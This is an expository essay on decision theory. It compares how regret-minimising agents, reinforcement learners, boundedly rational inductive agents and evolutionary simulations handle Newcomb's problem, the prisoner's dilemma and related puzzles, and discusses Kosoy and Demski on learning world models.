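Ordinary regret doesn't avoid this difficulty, and minimizing it can lead to the worst available policy. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the payoffs depend on the probability *p* that the agent takes one box. One-boxing pays 25 cents plus *p* × 50 cents, and two-boxing pays *p* × 25 cents more than that. An agent who always takes one box gets 75 cents, but two-boxing would have paid her $1, so her regret is 25 cents. An agent who always takes both gets 25 cents, the least any policy earns, but has no regret, because one-boxing would also have paid 25 cents.

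If we remove the bonus for two-boxing, both options always pay the same, so no policy has any regret. But one-boxers still earn three times as much as two-boxers.

### What trial and error teaches

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries different actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that brought higher rewards. Many such programs are *value-based*, meaning they estimate the average reward of each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how these programs behave when rewards depend on the program's policy as well as its actions.

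They give the example of a self-driving car that tries careful driving on some days and aggressive driving on others, at random. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, and the car has fewer accidents on careful days. But if a company sells thousands of cars that are always careful, other drivers will learn this and cut them off. The random trial doesn't show how well a car does when other drivers know it is careful.

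In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability *p* that the program takes one box, but he can't foresee what it will do in a particular round. One-boxing earns 10 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Two-boxing earns 15 with probability *p* and 5 otherwise.

| How often it takes one box | Average when it takes one | Average when it takes both | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
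| Always | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Half the time | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Never | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to take one box every time. But if a program that learns from its average rewards starts by taking one box half the time, two-boxing will earn it 10 on average and one-boxing only 5, so it will take both boxes more often. Both averages then fall, but two-boxing still earns 5 more, so the program keeps shifting until it almost always takes both boxes and earns about 5.

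Bell and colleagues prove a result about learning programs that meet three conditions: the program keeps trying every action, its reward estimates become accurate if its policy settles down, and it eventually almost always takes the action with the highest estimate. If such a program's policy settles down, it settles on a ratifiable one, meaning that no other action would earn a higher reward on average while the program follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. A program that stops experimenting early could keep taking one box, but only because it never learned what two-boxing pays.

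Some value-based programs never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller survives only if Death has gone to the other city. Suppose surviving is worth 10 and Death knows the traveller's probabilities. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time, which is worth 5 on average. A program that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate can't do this. It goes to one city until its estimate for that city falls, and then switches. Programs that start out more random and become less so slowly enough often do better. In a version where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of nothing, simulated programs of this kind reliably learned the best policy, which is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time.

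But a value-based program will learn to take one box if the predictor forecasts its choice in each round and is right 99% of the time. One-boxing then pays far more on average, and the program's estimates will reflect that. This fits the experiments in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), where unmodified learning programs faced with Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma learned the action with the highest expected utility.

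So what the program learns depends on whether the forecast varies with its actions or only with its policy, and on what the program scores. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work in which learners score whole policies and usually settle on the one with the highest average return. A program that compared "always take one box" with "always take both" would find average returns of 10 and 5. A designer can't learn from experience which kind of program to build unless she has already decided whether to judge acts or policies.

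A payoff can also depend on whether the agent learns at all. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that simulates the agent to find out whether it would have taken the same action if all its past rewards had been zero. If so, the agent gains 1 point, and otherwise it loses 1. So an agent that always does the same thing gets a perfect score, while one that changes its behaviour because of its rewards loses points. The payoff depends only on what the agent would do after various histories, so we can't dismiss the problem as one that rewards a particular kind of code.

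### Advice that keeps its promises

Oesterheld and colleagues propose a standard that never mentions what an untaken option would have paid. They call an agent who meets it a *boundedly rational inductive agent*. In each round she chooses an option and estimates her reward. She also considers a set of *hypotheses*, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The standard has two conditions:

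- In the long run, her estimates are not higher on average than the rewards she gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than she estimates, she must have evidence against it. She gets this evidence from rounds in which she does what it recommends. Over these tests, the total reward must fall further and further short of what the hypothesis promised.

Suppose she faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, with a predictor who forecasts her choice in each round and makes unpredictable errors 1% of the time. Consider the hypothesis that she should take one box and expect $980,000. If she keeps taking both boxes, she averages $11,000, and because she isn't allowed to overestimate, her estimates can't stay much above that. Her estimates then stay below $980,000, so she has to test the hypothesis. When she takes one box, she averages $990,000, which is more than the hypothesis predicted. She has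 no evidence against it, so from some point on she must estimate at least $980,000. To avoid overestimating, she must also earn that much on average, which requires taking one box about 99% of the time. The same argument works for any predicted reward below $990,000, so in the long run she almost always takes one box.

Another hypothesis might be that she should take both boxes and expect $1,001,000. She earns an average of $990,000 less than that per test, so she can reject it.

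An agent can meet the standard by holding an auction among the hypotheses. Each has an account and bids the reward it promises, up to the amount in the account. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that keeps promising more than it receives runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so it can eventually bid again after bad luck. Each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, but the amount handed out per round shrinks to zero.

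The standard leads to a sensible choice in a problem where regret is useless for comparing the options. One option pays 50 cents for certain. The other pays $1 if the agent's program takes the first option, and nothing otherwise. If her program doesn't randomize, her regret is 50 cents in every round whichever option she takes, because the other would have paid 50 cents more. This is a simplified form of the offer that extracts money from CDT agents. A hypothesis that recommends the certain option and promises 50 cents is always right, so an agent who meets the standard learns to take that option.

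But the standard isn't neutral between CDT and EDT, because it judges advice by the average reward of following it, which is close to how EDT judges an act. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally choose as EDT recommends. A causal decision theorist will point out that the one-boxer left $1,000 behind in every round. The standard doesn't count this against her because it ignores counterfactual rewards, including the money in the box she left, so it doesn't settle the disagreement about them.

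Their guarantee also assumes that one-boxing pays well whenever the agent does it. That assumption fails in Bell's version of the problem if she usually takes both boxes and tests one-boxing on rare, random occasions. The predictor can't foresee them, so she will usually find the box empty when she one-boxes, which gives her evidence against one-boxing.

The standard has two further limitations. It concerns only the long run, so an agent can meet it and still choose badly for the first million rounds. It also often allows many different results when two agents who meet it play each other, so we can predict little about how much they will earn from the fact that they meet it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they may learn to cooperate almost always, for about $2 a round each, or to defect almost always, for about $1. They may also settle on a pattern that averages $2.40 for one and $1.20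 for the other. All three results meet the standard because it requires only that each agent get at least what she could have guaranteed herself, which is $1.

### Letting the theories compete

A different test, modeled on evolution, is to put followers of several theories in one population, let the successful ones multiply, and see which theory spreads. Topper (2020) ran computer simulations of this kind in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, hoping to settle by experiment whether it is an advantage to be someone who leaves the $1,000 in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

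One simulation has 10,000 agents of three types, who meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 7 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. A lone defector gets 10, and the other player gets 1. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal that identifies the other player's type correctly 90% of the time. Cooperators always cooperate. Defectors, which represent CDT agents, always defect. FDT agents cooperate if the signal identifies the other player as an FDT agent, and otherwise defect.

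When the types are equally common, FDT agents average 6.8 points, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. After 100 games, the program removes 1% of the population, mostly low scorers, and replaces them with copies of mostly high-scoring agents. It also gives 0.1% of the agents a random new type. FDT agents took over in this simulation and in six more with randomly chosen payoffs. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents stopped cooperating and did no better than defectors. They began to win when the signal was right about 65% of the time.

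Topper also simulated the transparent problem, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. FDT agents average 9,910 and CDT agents average 1,100. FDT agents quickly took over the population, even when it began with only CDT agents.

The prisoner's dilemma result is less convincing when defectors start with a majority of nine to one. FDT agents still took over, which Topper regards as evidence that they can invade a population of CDT agents. But without random changes of type, the ratio stayed at about nine to one. Those changes push the types towards equal numbers regardless of what agents earn. Over the simulation's 1,500 generations, they alone would give about 78% of the places in the population a random new type at least once. Much of the invasion may therefore have happened because the program added FDT agents until there were enough of them to benefit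 from cooperating.

Topper leaves EDT out of the competition, citing its problems and its unpopularity. The omission matters more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the transparent problem. An EDT agent who receives a signal that she is facing another EDT agent has the same reason to cooperate as an FDT agent facing another FDT agent, so the prisoner's dilemma simulation gives no reason to prefer FDT to EDT. In the transparent problem, EDT agents would take both boxes when they saw the million, so they would presumably do as badly as CDT agents.

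The simulations also leave out agents who can disguise themselves. Suppose that everyone recognizes undisguised agents correctly, that some CDT agents look exactly like FDT agents, and that everyone knows how common each type is. With the dollar payoffs used earlier, the average earnings per game are:

| Population | FDT | Undisguised CDT | Disguised CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% FDT, 50% undisguised CDT | $1.50 | $1.00 | none present |
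| 50% FDT, 25% undisguised CDT, 25% disguised CDT | $1.25 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 20% FDT, 50% undisguised CDT, 30% disguised CDT | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

FDT agents win in the first population, but in the second, disguised CDT agents exploit them and win. In the third, only two in five of the agents who look like FDT agents really are. Cooperating with them would earn an FDT agent 80 cents on average, so she defects against everybody, and all three types earn the same. The agents' decision theories are the same in every row, so which type does best depends on who else is in the population and how easily they can recognize one another.

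Even a simulation that included every possible rival would test only some of what is in dispute. Selection favours types of agent according to their total earnings over all their games, including those in which a predictor leaves a box empty because of what he expects of them. Schwarz's objection to averaging over people who never meet the blackmailer therefore applies to selection too. Selection also works on behaviour, so it can't distinguish an FDT agent from a simple program that cooperates when a signal indicates it is facing its own type.

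### Where the agent's model comes from

In a comment on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden 2019), Vanessa Kosoy objects that the usual comparison of decision theories assumes we can separate learning a model of the world from choosing an act once we have the model. Philosophers give the agent a finished model, such as a causal diagram of Newcomb's problem, and ask which rule the agent should apply to it. Kosoy argues that a real agent has to learn everything it knows, and that a type of model is meaningful only together with a way of learning models of that type.

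Kosoy says that any reinforcement learner that faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly will learn to take one box, because doing so gets it the money. Such a learner can look like a CDT agent, since it treats its actions as having no earlier causes. But it learns a model in which taking one box *causes* the money to appear, so the causal links in the model needn't match physical causes.

The claim is too broad, since Bell's value-based learners take both boxes when the predictor knows only how likely they are to make each choice. Kosoy later describes that version of the problem as harder. Her general point still holds, because what a learner comes to treat as the effect of its act depends on how the predictor works and how the learner learns.

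Kosoy also has an answer to XOR blackmail, where EDT agents pay $1,000 because paying is evidence that they have no termites. She proposes a learner that uses *incomplete models*, which describe some things and leave others open. The learner chooses a policy by what its models guarantee in the worst case. With the figures used earlier, one model puts the chance of termites at 1%, regardless of whether a letter arrives or what the homeowner does. If this is true, refusing to pay limits the homeowner's average loss to $10,000. In another model, paying after a letter means no termites, which agrees with everything she will ever observe. But this model leaves open whether a letter will arrive, and if none does, she can't rule out losing the full $1,000,000. The first model offers the better guarantee, so she learns to refuse. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical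 RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares learners that plan for the worst case with ordinary reinforcement learners. It also claims that CDT and EDT both misrepresent the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

Counterfactual mugging is harder for this approach. Kosoy doubts that any agent could learn from observation that what it gets after heads depends on what it would have done after tails. If the agent can make commitments that the predictor sees, it can observe that those who commit to paying get the $10,000, which removes the difficulty. Demski worries that the agent might make foolish commitments before it knows enough, and Kosoy answers that commitments should expire. Kosoy is also not convinced that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve the problem without commitments.

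Demski agrees that we shouldn't study decisions apart from learning, but he doubts that repeated rewards are enough to explain one-boxing. Suppose the predictor fills the box according to what the agent did last time. One-boxing then costs her $1,000 in this round and gains her $1,000,000 in the next, so it is worthwhile if she gives the next round more than a thousandth of this round's weight. If she cares less than that, or there is no next round, she will take both boxes. Kosoy accepts this result, since such an agent prefers the immediate $1,000. Demski then imagines a predictor who gets even the first round right by reasoning about similar cases. An agent who predictably took one box would then be richer at once, however little she cared about the future.

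Kosoy asks how the agent could know that the predictor will be right the first time. If she has met many such predictors, she will have learned that one-boxing fills the box, which is again learning from repetition. Demski suggests that she could learn by practising on smaller problems of the same kind before she decides. In Agent Simulates Predictor, where too much calculation costs her the million, practice might teach her to settle on one-boxing early, while the predictor can still work out what she will do.

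Chris Leong objects that we can use a model that separates learning from deciding without believing that they are really separate, just as we can use calculus to find the volume of a sphere without believing that space is infinitely divisible. This seems a fair defence of the standard thought experiments as simplifications. But it leaves open which simplified model the agent should be given, and CDT, EDT and FDT agents may choose differently solely because of the model they are given.

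Someone who meets Newcomb's predictor only once has no earlier trials of her own to learn from. She can see from other people's winnings that those who take one box tend to leave richer, and she knows from her own experience of boxes that choosing one doesn't change what is already inside. She has to decide which of these lessons applies to her choice.
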